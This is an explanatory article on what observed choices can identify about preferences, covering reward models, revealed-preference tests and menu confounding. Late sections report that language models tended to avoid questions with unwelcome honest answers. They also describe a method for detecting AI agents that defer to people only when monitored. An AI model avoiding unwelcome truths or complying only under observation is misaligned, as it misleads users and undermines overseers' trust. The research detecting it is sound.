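# Econometric identification for learning values from observed choices

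## What observed choices can and cannot identify

Identification, in econometrics, concerns what we could learn about an unknown quantity from a given kind of data if we had an unlimited amount of it. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, traces the textbook case to 1915, when Philip Wright examined figures that seemed to show buyers wanting more pig iron at higher prices. He realized that demand had been shifting, so the figures really showed how much producers would supply at each price. More records of prices and quantities would not have corrected the mistake. Economists face a similar difficulty when they try to learn what people want from what they buy. This difficulty now also matters for artificial intelligence, because companies train AI systems on people's choices, such as clicks, purchases, ratings, and votes between two chatbot answers.

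A user might ask a health chatbot whether a painkiller is safe to take with a blood thinner, see two answers, one in plain words and one full of clinical detail, and click the one they think is better. The company collects many of these clicks and uses them to fit a reward model, a program that scores answers. The company then trains the chatbot to write answers that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

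The menu is the set of options the person chooses from, here the two answers on the screen. Utility is a number for how much a person wants an option, and the usual assumption is that people tend to pick the option with the higher utility. The learner is the system that infers preferences from choices, here the reward model with its training pipeline. The estimand is the exact quantity the company sets out to learn, such as "the share of all our users who would choose the clinical answer to this question." The company should define it before picking a method. "What users like" is too vague to be an estimand because it doesn't specify which users or which options they are comparing.

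An estimand is identified if unlimited data, together with the stated assumptions, would leave only one possible value for it. Lewbel points out that even a perfect experiment requires some assumptions. Often the data and assumptions only narrow the estimand to a range, and economists then call it partially identified. Lewbel gives the example of a survey that records only what fraction of their budgets people spend on food. If the average is 30 percent, the average share for clothing must lie between 0 and 70 percent, and surveying more people about food would not narrow that range.

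### The Bradley-Terry model and its missing constant

Most reward models rest on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write x for the prompt, y and y′ for the two answers, and r(x,y) for the reward of an answer. Then

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ turns any difference in reward into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give 50 percent, and a lead of one unit gives about 73 percent. Economists call this formula the binary logit. It is a random utility model, in which each person picks the option with the highest utility, and utilities vary across people or occasions.

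Only the difference between the two rewards enters the formula. Add the same amount to both answers and nothing observable changes:

| Amount added to both | Reward, clinical answer | Reward, plain answer | Difference | Probability of choosing clinical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 73.1% |
| +5 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 73.1% |
| −100 | −98 | −99 | 1 | 73.1% |

The amount added, c(x), can also differ from prompt to prompt. Since [r(x,y) + c(x)] − [r(x,y′) + c(x)] = r(x,y) − r(x,y′), the company could add 5 to the reward of every answer to the painkiller question and subtract 100 from the reward of every answer to a question about sleep without changing any choice probability. So the clicks identify reward differences between answers to the same prompt, but not the level of reward for each prompt, and they can't establish whether both answers to the painkiller question are excellent or both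 are dangerous.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives an example in which the missing reward level changes how two situations rank. The choice is whether to keep or replace an engine, at low or high mileage. The true reward for keeping it is 1.0 at low mileage and 0.2 at high mileage, and the true reward for replacing it is −0.5 at both. Rawat recovers rewards with the formula behind direct preference optimization, a method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. The recovered rewards preserve the gaps between keeping and replacing, 1.5 at low mileage and 0.7 at high mileage, but not the levels. Keeping the engine now scores 0.24 at low mileage and 0.30 at high mileage, which reverses the true order.

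Lewbel calls a restriction a free normalization when it does not affect anything the analyst cares about. Fixing the average reward at zero for each prompt is free if the company only ranks answers within prompts, but not if someone uses the scores to find out which questions the chatbot handles worst. That use requires asking whether an answer meets a fixed standard, such as being acceptable at all. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that two such standards are enough to identify both the average and the spread of an answer's reward in a model where rewards are normally distributed. Even differences in reward are not always identified. *ResponseRank* (2025) restates the classical condition that two items' scores can be compared only if a chain of comparisons links the items.

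### What a split vote can mean

Under Bradley-Terry, a vote near 50–50 means that two answers are nearly equal in value. That interpretation comes from the formula, and others fit the same votes. If 70 percent of people choose the clinical answer, everyone might be alike and choose it seven times in ten. It could also be that 70 percent of people always want it and 30 percent never do. A third possibility is that 40 percent want it and the other 60 percent have no preference and click at random, so half of them, another 30 percent of the total, would choose it too.

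Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous forced choices identify only the net lean toward one answer. The amount of lasting disagreement and the share of people without a preference are only partially identified. With a 70–30 vote, that share could be anything from 0 to 60 percent, even in the favorable case where people without a preference choose like a fair coin. The distinction matters because a company should average out wavering but might write different answers for groups that lastingly disagree. Two changes to the interface can distinguish wavering from lasting disagreement: asking some people the same question twice and adding a "no preference" button. In the 70–30 example, if everyone wavers, people asked twice contradict themselves 42 percent of the time, as often as two strangers contradict each other. If the split is lasting, they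 never contradict themselves. Saravanan and colleagues checked their results only on simulated data, but the results are proofs, and the extra questions add little expense.

A more worrying possibility is that one answer is much better and readers fail to notice. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) models this by multiplying the reward difference by an attention factor. Suppose the plain answer omits a dangerous interaction, so the true difference is 3, but readers skim and attention is 0.1. The product is 0.3, and about 57 percent choose the better answer. A trivial difference of 0.3 that everyone notices gives the same 57 percent. Xing proves that ordinary comparison data cannot separate reward from attention, or either from a habit such as favoring the answer on the left.

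Some of this misfit can be detected in the choices themselves. On a single scale of rewards, if A leads B by one unit and B leads C by one, then A must lead C by two and win about 88 percent of the time. Xing examined votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two language models, and found larger departures from this pattern than sampling noise can explain, so no single score per model reproduces those votes. Uneven attention would produce such departures, but there are other possible explanations. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) attributes cycles in preference to different features dominating different comparisons.

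### When an association has a causal reading

The company wants to predict how people would click if shown pairs of answers they never saw. Statisticians handle such questions with potential outcomes. A potential outcome is the click a particular person would make if shown a particular prompt and pair of answers. There is one for every possible combination of person, prompt and pair, and the company observes only the few that correspond to what each person actually saw.

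*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) applies this framework to preference data. The prompt and the two answers correspond to a medical treatment, and the click is the outcome. Three assumptions are then sufficient for a causal interpretation.

- **Consistency.** The recorded click is the one the person would make when faced with that prompt and those answers. A logging error, or an answer that the screen cut short, would break this.
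- **No confounding.** Confounding means that a hidden cause affects both what people are shown and what they choose, so that association misleads about cause.
- **Overlap.** Every kind of person has some chance of being shown each option being compared. Some papers call this positivity.

If all three conditions hold, the share of clicks among the people who saw a pair equals the share one would get by showing it to everybody. Under Bradley-Terry, applying the inverse of σ to this share gives the reward difference. For example, a share of 73.1 percent gives a difference of 1.

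Chat logs easily violate the second assumption, because people write their own prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about specialist topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like such answers more than other people do. To illustrate the possible error with made-up numbers, suppose 10 percent of the health chatbot's users have medical training, and 80 percent of them prefer the clinical answer when asking the painkiller question, compared with 30 percent of everyone else. If a random sample of users chose between the answers, the clinical one would get 35 percent of clicks. But if trained people type 90 percent of such questions, it gets 75 percent of the recorded clicks, and the fitted reward difference has the wrong sign for the user base as a whole.

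Whether 75 percent is an error depends on the estimand. It is the number the company needs if the same mix of people will keep asking this question. But it is misleading if the company wants to know what lay users prefer, or if the reward model generalizes a preference for clinical detail to questions that lay users ask.

A company that records medical training can compute the share within each group and reweight. This requires overlap, meaning that some untrained people must have asked the question. If none did, the clicks contain no information about the untrained 90 percent of users, and the share for the whole population could be anywhere between 8 and 98 percent.

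Literal overlap is impossible in practice with text, because most prompts and answers occur only once. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore assume that the reward depends on a limited set of features, such as truthfulness or length. The data then need to contain only every combination of features, rather than every prompt and answer. Some combinations are rare, however. Complete answers are seldom short, for example, so there is little data on answers that are both.

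### Two experiments on overlap and confounding

To measure the harm from limited overlap, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores each answer from 0 to 5 on truthfulness and instruction-following. They generated the preference labels themselves, from a reward that gave truthfulness a weight of one quarter and instruction-following three quarters. They then built training sets of 15,000 comparisons with different correlations between the two features, and fitted standard Bradley-Terry models using only the texts and labels.

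As the correlation in training rose from zero to 0.9, accuracy fell only from 69.3 to 67.6 percent on new comparisons with the same correlation, but from 64.5 to 57.8 percent on comparisons where one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. Such conflicts show how much each feature counts, and they become scarce as the correlation rises. If the features are normally distributed, conflicts make up half of all pairs at zero correlation and about 14 percent at 0.9. Part of the gap between the two tests arises because conflicting pairs were harder even at zero correlation, but the further drop of almost seven points comes from the correlation. The correlation across UltraFeedback is 0.63, so the problem also occurs in ordinary data. More data would eventually solve it, because conflicting pairs still occur, though rarely.

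Their experiment on confounding used HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some labelers judged answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, each group on its own kind of prompt. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, had added synthetic labels, so that every comparison had a verdict under both goals. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could thus vary how often a labeler's goal matched the type of prompt, from 50 percent (no confounding) to 100 percent (the original data). They trained three reward models on 30,000 comparisons each. The base model received the labeler's goal as one more input. The two-headed model had a shared representation of the text and a separate output for each goal. The adversarial model also penalized any trace of the goal in that shared representation. Accuracy on mismatched cases, such as a helpfulness verdict on a prompt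 meant to provoke harm, came out as follows, with 50 percent as the level of pure guessing:

| Goal matches prompt type in training | Base | Two-headed | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

The better designs help as long as the training data includes some mismatched cases. When 100 percent of the training cases are matched, these designs don't help, and the simplest model does slightly better. Accuracy on matched cases stayed between 64 and 68 percent throughout, so a company that tested only on data like its training data would not notice the problem.

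All three models were also given each labeler's goal, which chat logs do not contain. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking people why they made their choices. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, using reasons such as "avoids collisions". They report up to 1.5 times the reward accuracy of baselines when conditions changed after training. When the cause remains hidden, economists look for an instrument, a source of variation that affects the outcome only by changing what people are exposed to.

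### Pooling people who disagree

Even without confounding, a reward model that gives each answer a single score has to merge the preferences of people who want different things. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, when all pairs are equally likely to come up, the standard fit ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores an option by how often it beats the others on average. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose mostly well-off users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Training on their votes makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which benefits them little and greatly harms the students who need it. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example in which 70 percent of people gain 1 unit of utility from an option and 30 percent lose 4. Average utility is 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5, yet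 the option wins about 52 percent of the votes and gets a positive score, and raising the loss to 400 would hardly change the vote. The paper's estimator fits the reward by how often it predicts the winning answer, regardless of the size of the predicted difference. It recovers the ranking by average utility if tastes are spread symmetrically around the average. In simulations with AI stand-ins for real people, whose tastes did not have to be symmetric, it cut disagreement with the population's true preferences from 12 to 8 percent. It would still fail in the two-group example, where tastes are asymmetric and the majority favors an option that lowers average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can recover average utility in general from comparisons alone, however much data it has.

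### Whose preference, over which options, for what use

A company should therefore decide whose preferences it wants to learn before it chooses a method. The people who typed the painkiller question, all users of the chatbot, and the patients who will live with the advice are different populations, and the clicks come only from the first. Rawat makes the same point about paid labelers, noting that a reward model trained on the pooled votes of an unrepresentative group of contractors optimizes some implicit compromise among those contractors. If the company wants an average across people, it must also decide whether to count everyone's vote equally or to weight people by how much they stand to gain or lose, which requires information beyond votes.

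A preference for the clinical answer over one particular plain answer is no evidence about a third answer that the chatbot never wrote, unless the company assumes that preferences depend on known features of the answers. Choices are even harder to interpret when the learner itself selects which options to offer, or when the analyst does not know which options people had or considered. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) calls this last problem "formidable."

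How much the company must identify depends on the intended use. To pick the better of two answers for the people who usually ask, it needs only the sign of the reward difference, which ordinary clicks may well identify. To decide whether the chatbot should answer such questions at all, it needs the level of the reward, which Bradley-Terry does not identify. If the aim is to make patients better off, the company also needs reason to believe that people click on the answer that is better for them.

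## Testing whether choices fit a stable preference

Fitting a reward model makes sense only if people's choices follow some stable preference. Economists can check this before they estimate anything, by looking for choices that contradict each other. Paul Samuelson proposed the idea in 1938 for consumers, who choose among the baskets of goods they can afford at current prices. If a shopper buys one basket when she could have afforded another, she reveals a preference for the basket she bought. She violates Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference if she later buys the other basket when she could still afford the first.

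The shopper in this example breaks the axiom:

| | Coffee price | Tea price | Basket bought | Spent | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $2 | $1 | 7 coffees, 6 teas | $20 | $16 |
| Week 2 | $1 | $2 | 4 coffees, 8 teas | $20 | $19 |

In week 1 she could have bought the week 2 basket and kept $4, and in week 2 she could have bought the week 1 basket and kept $1. If she always prefers more to less, she would have to prefer each basket to the other, so no stable preference explains both purchases.

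### Afriat's theorem

Samuelson thought the weak axiom was enough to recover a utility function. But with three or more goods, choices can be consistent in every pair and still go round in a circle. Suppose the prices of three goods are (3, 1, 3), (3, 3, 1) and (1, 3, 3) in successive weeks, and a shopper buys the baskets (2, 1, 0), (0, 2, 1) and (1, 0, 2):

| Prices of | Cost of basket 1 | Cost of basket 2 | Cost of basket 3 |
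|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $7 (bought) | $5 | $9 |
| Week 2 | $9 | $7 (bought) | $5 |
| Week 3 | $5 | $9 | $7 (bought) |

A consumer's choices reveal a preference for basket 1 over 2, for 2 over 3, and for 3 over 1. These choices satisfy the weak axiom because no two weeks' choices conflict directly.

The generalized axiom of revealed preference applies to cycles of choices of any length. Write pᵢ for the prices in week i and xᵢ for the basket bought, so that pᵢ·xⱼ is what basket j would have cost in week i. If p₁·x₂ ≤ p₁·x₁, p₂·x₃ ≤ p₂·x₂, and so on back to pₙ·x₁ ≤ pₙ·xₙ, the axiom requires every one of these to be an equality. The test is based on Afriat's theorem, proved in *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data* (Afriat, 1964). The theorem states that a finite record of purchases satisfies the axiom if and only if some utility function, increasing in every good,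 makes each basket the best one the shopper could afford. Hal Varian gave the axiom its present form in 1982.

The theorem also turns the search for a utility function into a set of inequalities that a computer can solve. The analyst looks for a utility Uᵢ for each basket and a positive number λᵢ, the value of an extra dollar in week i, such that for every pair of weeks

Uⱼ ≤ Uᵢ + λᵢ(pᵢ·xⱼ − pᵢ·xᵢ).

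The utility of basket j can exceed that of basket i by at most λᵢ times the extra amount j would have cost in week i. For the coffee and tea shopper, the inequalities are U₂ ≤ U₁ − 4λ₁ and U₁ ≤ U₂ − λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −4λ₁ − λ₂, which is impossible when both λs are positive.

When a solution exists, there are usually many, so the purchases only partially identify the preference. Some of its features, such as diminishing returns, can't be tested with any finite record of this kind. If any increasing utility function fits the purchases, so does a concave one, in which extra units are worth less and less.

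### How badly choices fail, and how easily they pass

Real shoppers make small mistakes, and a pass-or-fail test treats a one-cent inconsistency like a large one. Afriat's efficiency index, also called the critical cost efficiency index, measures how large the inconsistencies are. The calculation multiplies every budget by a number e between 0 and 1, and counts a basket as a rejected alternative only if it would have cost no more than the reduced budget. The index is the highest e below which all contradictions disappear.

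In the coffee and tea example, the week 2 basket counts as a rejected alternative in week 1 if 20e ≥ 16, or e ≥ 0.80. The week 1 basket counts as one in week 2 if 20e ≥ 19, or e ≥ 0.95. The contradiction requires both comparisons, so it disappears once e falls below 0.95, and the index is 0.95. The shopper's choices are within 5 percent of her budget, or $1, of fitting a stable preference.

A shopper with no preference would usually pass this test. Suppose she spends the full $20 each week but picks the number of coffees at random in week 1 and the number of teas at random in week 2, each between 0 and 10. She contradicts herself only if both numbers exceed 6⅔, which happens one time in nine. She passes the other 89 percent of the time, so passing is almost no evidence of a stable preference. If income rises and prices stay the same, a shopper who spends everything can't fail. The test has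 power only when there are many budgets and they cross.

The same applies to comparisons of chatbot answers, where choices contradict a stable preference if they form a cycle, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. Someone who clicks at random on all three pairs avoids a cycle 75 percent of the time. With five answers and all ten pairs, random clicking avoids a cycle only 12 percent of the time.

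The assumption that more is better applies to shopping baskets but not to chatbot answers. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017) note in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* that complete indifference is consistent with any behavior, since a person who doesn't care may pick anything. A cycle of choices, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, is therefore evidence against a stable preference only if the analyst rules out ties, for example by offering a "no preference" button.

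Even a perfect score on a powerful test would show only that the choices are consistent. A user who always clicks the more confident answer to a medical question will never produce a cycle, as long as confidence can be put on a single scale. If confident answers are often wrong, this user's choices will be consistent but often bad for their health.

### Choices that vary from one occasion to the next

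People who face the same menu twice often choose differently, and this alone violates a strict reading of Samuelson's axiom. Random utility models allow for it by writing the utility of an option x as u(x) + ε(x), where u(x) is fixed and ε(x) varies. Testing for a stable preference then requires data on how often people choose each option.

One consequence is regularity: adding an option to a menu cannot raise the share of any option that was already there. If the clinical answer is the best of three on some occasion, it is also the best of any two that include it. The stricter condition of independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) requires the ratio between two options' shares to be the same in every menu that contains both. These made-up shares violate each condition in turn:

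| Menu | Plain | Clinical | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two answers | 60% | 40% | |
| The same two, plus a clumsier clinical answer | 45% | 50% | 5% |
| Two other answers | 50% | 50% | |
| The same two, plus a reworded copy of the plain one | 25% | 50% | 25% |

In the first two rows, the clumsy answer makes the good clinical answer look better by comparison, and the clinical answer's share rises from 40 to 50 percent. This violates regularity, so no random utility model can reproduce it. In the last two rows no share rises, but the ratio of clinical to plain goes from 1 to 2, which violates IIA. These users' choices still fit a stable preference, because the half who want a plain answer now divide their clicks between two of them.

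The Luce rule gives each option a positive number u and sets its choice probability to u divided by the sum of u over the menu, so it always satisfies IIA. Bradley-Terry is the Luce rule for menus of two, with u equal to e raised to the reward. A company that extends its reward model to menus of three would predict a probability of one third for each answer in the last row, and would be badly wrong about the clinical answer.

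Choices between pairs of options can't violate regularity, but they can violate random utility. Suppose 60 percent of people choose A over B, 60 percent B over C, and 60 percent C over A. These majorities form a cycle, but a population of people with stable rankings can produce them. Any single ranking agrees with at most two of the three majorities, so the three shares can add up to at most 200 percent, and here they add up to 180. If each majority were 70 percent, the total would be 210 percent, and no mixture of stable rankings could explain it. All of these checks assume that menus don't depend on what people were about to choose, and they can become uninformative when a learner selects the menus.

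### Why frequencies need an assumption about noise

Even if the choices pass, the option chosen more often may have the lower average utility. Suppose a reader compares the same two answers many times. On 60 percent of these occasions, she prefers the plain answer by 1 unit. On the other 40 percent, she is about to see her doctor and prefers the clinical answer by 2.75 units. She usually picks the plain answer, but the clinical answer's utility is higher on average by 0.4 × 2.75 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.5. So we can't infer even the sign of the average utility difference from choice frequencies unless we restrict the noise. The logit formula does this by assuming that the noise has a particular symmetric shape.

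Chambers and colleagues use weaker assumptions. They assume that a person picks their preferred option more than half the time, without specifying how much more. They also assume that whenever one option is at least as good as another, there are options close to these two between which the person has a strict preference. They then look for the preference that contradicts the fewest observed choices, and prove that it converges to the true one as the number of randomly drawn pairs grows. The first assumption rules out the case of the reader in the example, because it defines her preference by what she picks most often.

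*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) replaces the assumption about noise with data on how long people take to choose. People generally decide faster when one option is much better, so the time a choice takes indicates the size of the utility difference on that occasion. The test compares the share of occasions on which the person has chosen the clinical answer by a given cutoff time with the share on which they have chosen the plain one. If the clinical answer's share is at least as large at every cutoff, it has the higher average utility, whatever the shape of the noise.

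Fast clinical choices occur when the difference strongly favors the clinical answer, and fast plain choices occur when it strongly favors the plain one. If, for every size, differences larger than that size favor the clinical answer at least as often as the plain one, then the average difference can't favor the plain answer. For the reader above, suppose that her strong clinical choices take 2 seconds and her weak plain ones take 6. After 4 seconds the clinical answer leads by 40 percent to 0, but after 8 seconds the plain one leads by 60 to 40. Neither leads throughout, so under this method we correctly infer no preference from the majority. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also show that if the noise is symmetric, response times can reveal preferences between pairs that the person never compared.

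### Response times in preference learning

Machine learning researchers have mostly used a more specific model, the drift-diffusion model from psychology. Evidence accumulates at an average speed equal to the reward difference r, plus random noise, until it reaches a barrier at +a or −a, and the person then picks the corresponding answer. Ignoring the times gives back Bradley-Terry. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use the fact that, with a = 1, the reward difference equals the average choice (coded +1 or −1) divided by the average response time. Their formulas give these values:

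| Reward difference | Probability of choosing the better answer | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 88.1% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |

When the difference in reward between two options rises from 2 to 3, the choice probability barely changes, so a learner would need a great many choices to tell the two differences apart. The average response time, however, falls by almost a third. For rewards that are linear in known features, Sawarni and colleagues prove that the error of the usual fit grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, but only polynomially when the fit also uses response times. Their experiments are consistent with this, but they use response times simulated from the drift-diffusion model itself, so they can't show whether people behave this way.

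*A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (Echenique, Fallah and Jordan, 2025) reanalyzed an experiment in which participants chose between payments at different dates. Using response times and 100 choices per person, its model predicted 40 other choices with an average error of 6 percent, lower than the same model's error without response times. Participants' estimated patience was also higher when the model included response times.

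Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, tried to predict the choices of people not in the training data from a few examples of each new group's decisions. On food choices from 42 participants, with 16 examples, adding response times raised accuracy from 63.1 to 70.5 percent for new people and from 67.5 to 71.0 percent for people seen in training. They also proved that a simple transformer cannot adapt correctly to every new person from choices alone, even with unlimited examples. This limit comes more from the transformer than from the data. Each person's choices in their setup follow a Bradley-Terry model with known features, so a learner that fitted the model directly to one person could identify that person's tastes from enough varied choices.

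Response times are hard for a chatbot company to interpret because they depend on more than the strength of a user's preference. A long answer takes longer to read, and an inattentive user who clicks immediately would seem to have strong preferences. A cautious user waits for more evidence, which the drift-diffusion model represents as a higher barrier, a. When barriers differ between users, the average choice divided by the average time equals r/a rather than the preference strength r, so a cautious user with strong preferences can get the same value as a hasty user with weak ones. Choice frequencies depend on a·r, so combining the two measures can separate these users, but only with enough data on each user.

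### AI systems as the choosers

Researchers now apply the same tests to AI systems, where a preference means only a disposition to choose one thing over another. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 language models choose between pairs of tasks and then do the one they picked. On a set of 200 questions, cycles were rarer in more capable models, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the log probability of a cycle.

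Part of this reflects a habit of favoring whichever option comes first or second. If the order is randomized, a model that always picks the first option produces as many cycles as one that chooses at random. Without the most position-biased models, the correlation was −0.60 on the questions but only −0.25 on a set of occupational tasks, where it could easily be chance. More consistent choices are also not necessarily better. All 20 models tended to avoid questions whose honest answer the asker would not welcome. The estimated effect corresponds to picking such a question over an otherwise similar one about 14 percent of the time.

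Decisions under uncertainty are harder to interpret, because a choice depends on beliefs as well as preferences. An AI system that diagnoses a disease might weigh missed cases heavily, or it might assign the disease a high probability. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, separate the two. They ask the system for the probability that a patient has the disease, then ask it in a separate prompt to diagnose disease, diagnose no disease, or defer. They then fit a logit model to find the losses from a false positive, a false negative and a deferral that best explain the decisions, given the stated probabilities. This method identifies only the ratios of these losses.

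To see how costs imply decisions, suppose a false positive costs 1, a false negative 4 and a deferral 0.5. At a 30 percent probability of disease, diagnosing it has an expected cost of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, ruling it out costs 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, and deferring costs 0.5, so the system should defer. At 60 percent, the expected costs are 0.4, 2.4 and 0.5, and it should diagnose the disease. Yamin and colleagues computed how often four systems released in 2025 made the decision that their costs implied, across four medical problems:

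| System | Costs it reported | Costs fitted to its decisions | Fitted, with true probability in the prompt | Fitted, with target costs in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 89.8% | 77.4% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 99.2% | 77.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 90.6% | 76.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 98.8% | 73.7% |

The systems' own reports described their decisions poorly, so a hospital shouldn't rely on asking an AI system how it weighs missed cases against false alarms. The comparison somewhat favors the fitted costs, which were chosen to match these same decisions. A high score can also be weak evidence of a stable preference. Under the ordinary prompt, some systems deferred on almost every case, and always deferring is consistent with a deferral cost near zero. As with the uncrossed budgets, decisions that hardly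 vary give a system little chance to fail the test.

The scores near 100 percent hold only within one kind of prompt. If a system had one stable set of costs, giving it the true probability would change only its beliefs, and Yamin and colleagues could predict the benefit from the costs they had already fitted. Those predictions correlated at −0.26 with the actual benefits. Refitting the costs to the new decisions raised the correlation to 0.75. Including a probability in the prompt made the systems act as if deferring had become more costly. People's choices also shift with features of the situation such as defaults, and a test that holds those features fixed will not detect the shift.

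Yamin and colleagues also told the systems which costs to use. The fitted costs usually moved toward the instructed values, but some stopped short, some overshot and a minority moved the wrong way. Gains predicted by assuming that the systems followed the instruction fully correlated at 0.56 with the actual gains, compared with 0.91 for gains predicted from the costs that the systems actually adopted. Anyone who gives such an instruction should therefore re-estimate the costs afterwards.

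### Separating a person's preferences from an AI agent's

When an AI agent books a hotel for someone, its choice may reflect the person's preferences, its own dispositions, or some of each. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, models this as a mixture of two Luce rules, which he calls the Luce Alignment Model. The agent chooses option x from menu S with probability

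ρ(x,S) = α · u(x)/Σu + (1 − α) · v(x)/Σv,

where u is the person's utility, v is the agent's own, and the sums run over the options in S. The weight α is compliance, the probability that the agent follows the person. Alignment is the similarity of u and v. An agent with very different preferences but α = 1 chooses exactly as an aligned agent would, yet a small drop in its compliance could do the person much more harm.

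Each Luce rule satisfies IIA, but Suleymanov proves that the agent's mixture of two such rules does so only if α is 0 or 1, or if u and v are the same up to scale. A violation therefore indicates a partly compliant agent with preferences of its own, and the size of the violation helps identify how compliant the agent is.

His laboratory case assumes that the analyst sees both the person's choices and the agent's. Take three hotels, with these shares adapted from his example:

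| | A, from all three | B, from all three | C, from all three | A, from A and B | B, from A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 3/5 | 2/5 |
| Agent | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 7/15 | 8/15 |

With all three hotels available, the agent looks indifferent. But its ratio of A to B changes from 1 to 7/8 when C disappears, which violates IIA. Let S be the menu of three and T the menu of two, and write ρ for the agent's shares and h for the person's. Suleymanov's formula for compliance divides the agent's own instability by a combined measure for the two choosers:

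α = [ρ(A,S)ρ(B,T) − ρ(B,S)ρ(A,T)] / [ρ(A,S)h(B,T) + h(A,S)ρ(B,T) − ρ(B,S)h(A,T) − h(B,S)ρ(A,T)].

The numerator is 1/45 and the denominator is 2/45, so α = 1/2. Subtracting half of the person's shares from the agent's and rescaling gives the agent's own choices from the full menu: 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. The person values the hotels in the ratio 3:2:1 and the agent in the ratio 1:2:3. This works whenever the agent's choices differ from the person's. If they are identical, no amount of data can distinguish a fully aligned agent from a fully compliant one.

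In the field, the analyst may see only the agent's choices. Suleymanov proves that with at least four options and a violation of IIA, these choices still identify the two utilities and their weights, except in rare special cases. But the analyst can't tell which utility is the person's, and so which weight measures compliance, because swapping u with v and α with 1 − α leaves every choice probability unchanged. In his example, the analyst learns that two opposed preferences control the choices with weights of 3/4 and 1/4, and can measure how far apart they are, but can't tell which one is the person's. Suleymanov suggests comparing compliance in the laboratory and the field to detect agents that defer to people only when monitored. This comparison requires the analyst to know the person's utility from the laboratory, or to assume that the agent is compliant more than half the time.

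Suleymanov proves these theorems for a model and doesn't test them on real agents. Their weakness is that IIA can fail even when an agent is fully loyal. For example, a loyal agent might copy users who split their clicks between two versions of the plain answer. Adding the second version would change its shares from 50–50 to 25–50–25. An even mixture of one chooser who almost always wants the clinical answer and another who almost never does would produce the same shares. With field data alone, the analyst could therefore mistake the loyal agent for a half-compliant one with opposite preferences. In the laboratory, the person's own choices would also violate IIA, which would show that the model doesn't apply.

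## When the learner selects the options people choose from

Tests of stable preference often compare the choices that people make from different menus. This comparison is fair only if the groups who see each menu have the same mix of tastes. An experimenter can ensure this by assigning menus at random, but a recommender system builds each person's menu from a prediction of what that person wants. People's tastes then affect both the menu they see and the option they pick, so an analyst can mistake a difference between people for an effect of the menu. In *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice*, Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson (2021) named this problem choice set confounding.

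### A decoy effect without a decoy

Wang (2026), in *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus*, illustrates the problem with a food-delivery platform. The city has two restaurants, Aki, which serves sushi, and Bella Napoli, which serves pizza. Half of the users always prefer Aki, and the other half always prefer Bella Napoli. A third restaurant, Chiyo, then joins the platform with high-end sushi that nobody wants to order online. The platform has no past orders to tell it who might like Chiyo, so it adds Chiyo mainly to the feeds of people who have ordered sushi before. Sushi lovers get the longer feed 90 percent of the time, and pizza lovers get it 10 percent of the time. With 1,000 users, this gives:

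| | Feed without Chiyo | Feed with Chiyo | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi lovers, who order from Aki | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Pizza lovers, who order from Bella Napoli | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Aki's share of orders | 10% | 90% | 50% |

Chiyo doesn't change anyone's order, but an analyst who has only the feeds and the orders will see Aki's share jump from 10 to 90 percent when Chiyo appears. This looks like a textbook decoy effect, in which an unattractive sushi restaurant makes the other one look better. It also violates regularity, because Aki's share rises when the menu grows. If the platform took this for a decoy effect and added Chiyo to every feed, Aki would get 50 percent of orders, the same as if Chiyo left.

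### Why any choices fit rational people

Wang proves that, whatever menus people saw and whatever they chose, some population of rational people, combined with some way of assigning menus, would produce the same record. Rational here means only that each person has a fixed ranking of the options and picks the highest-ranked one on the menu.

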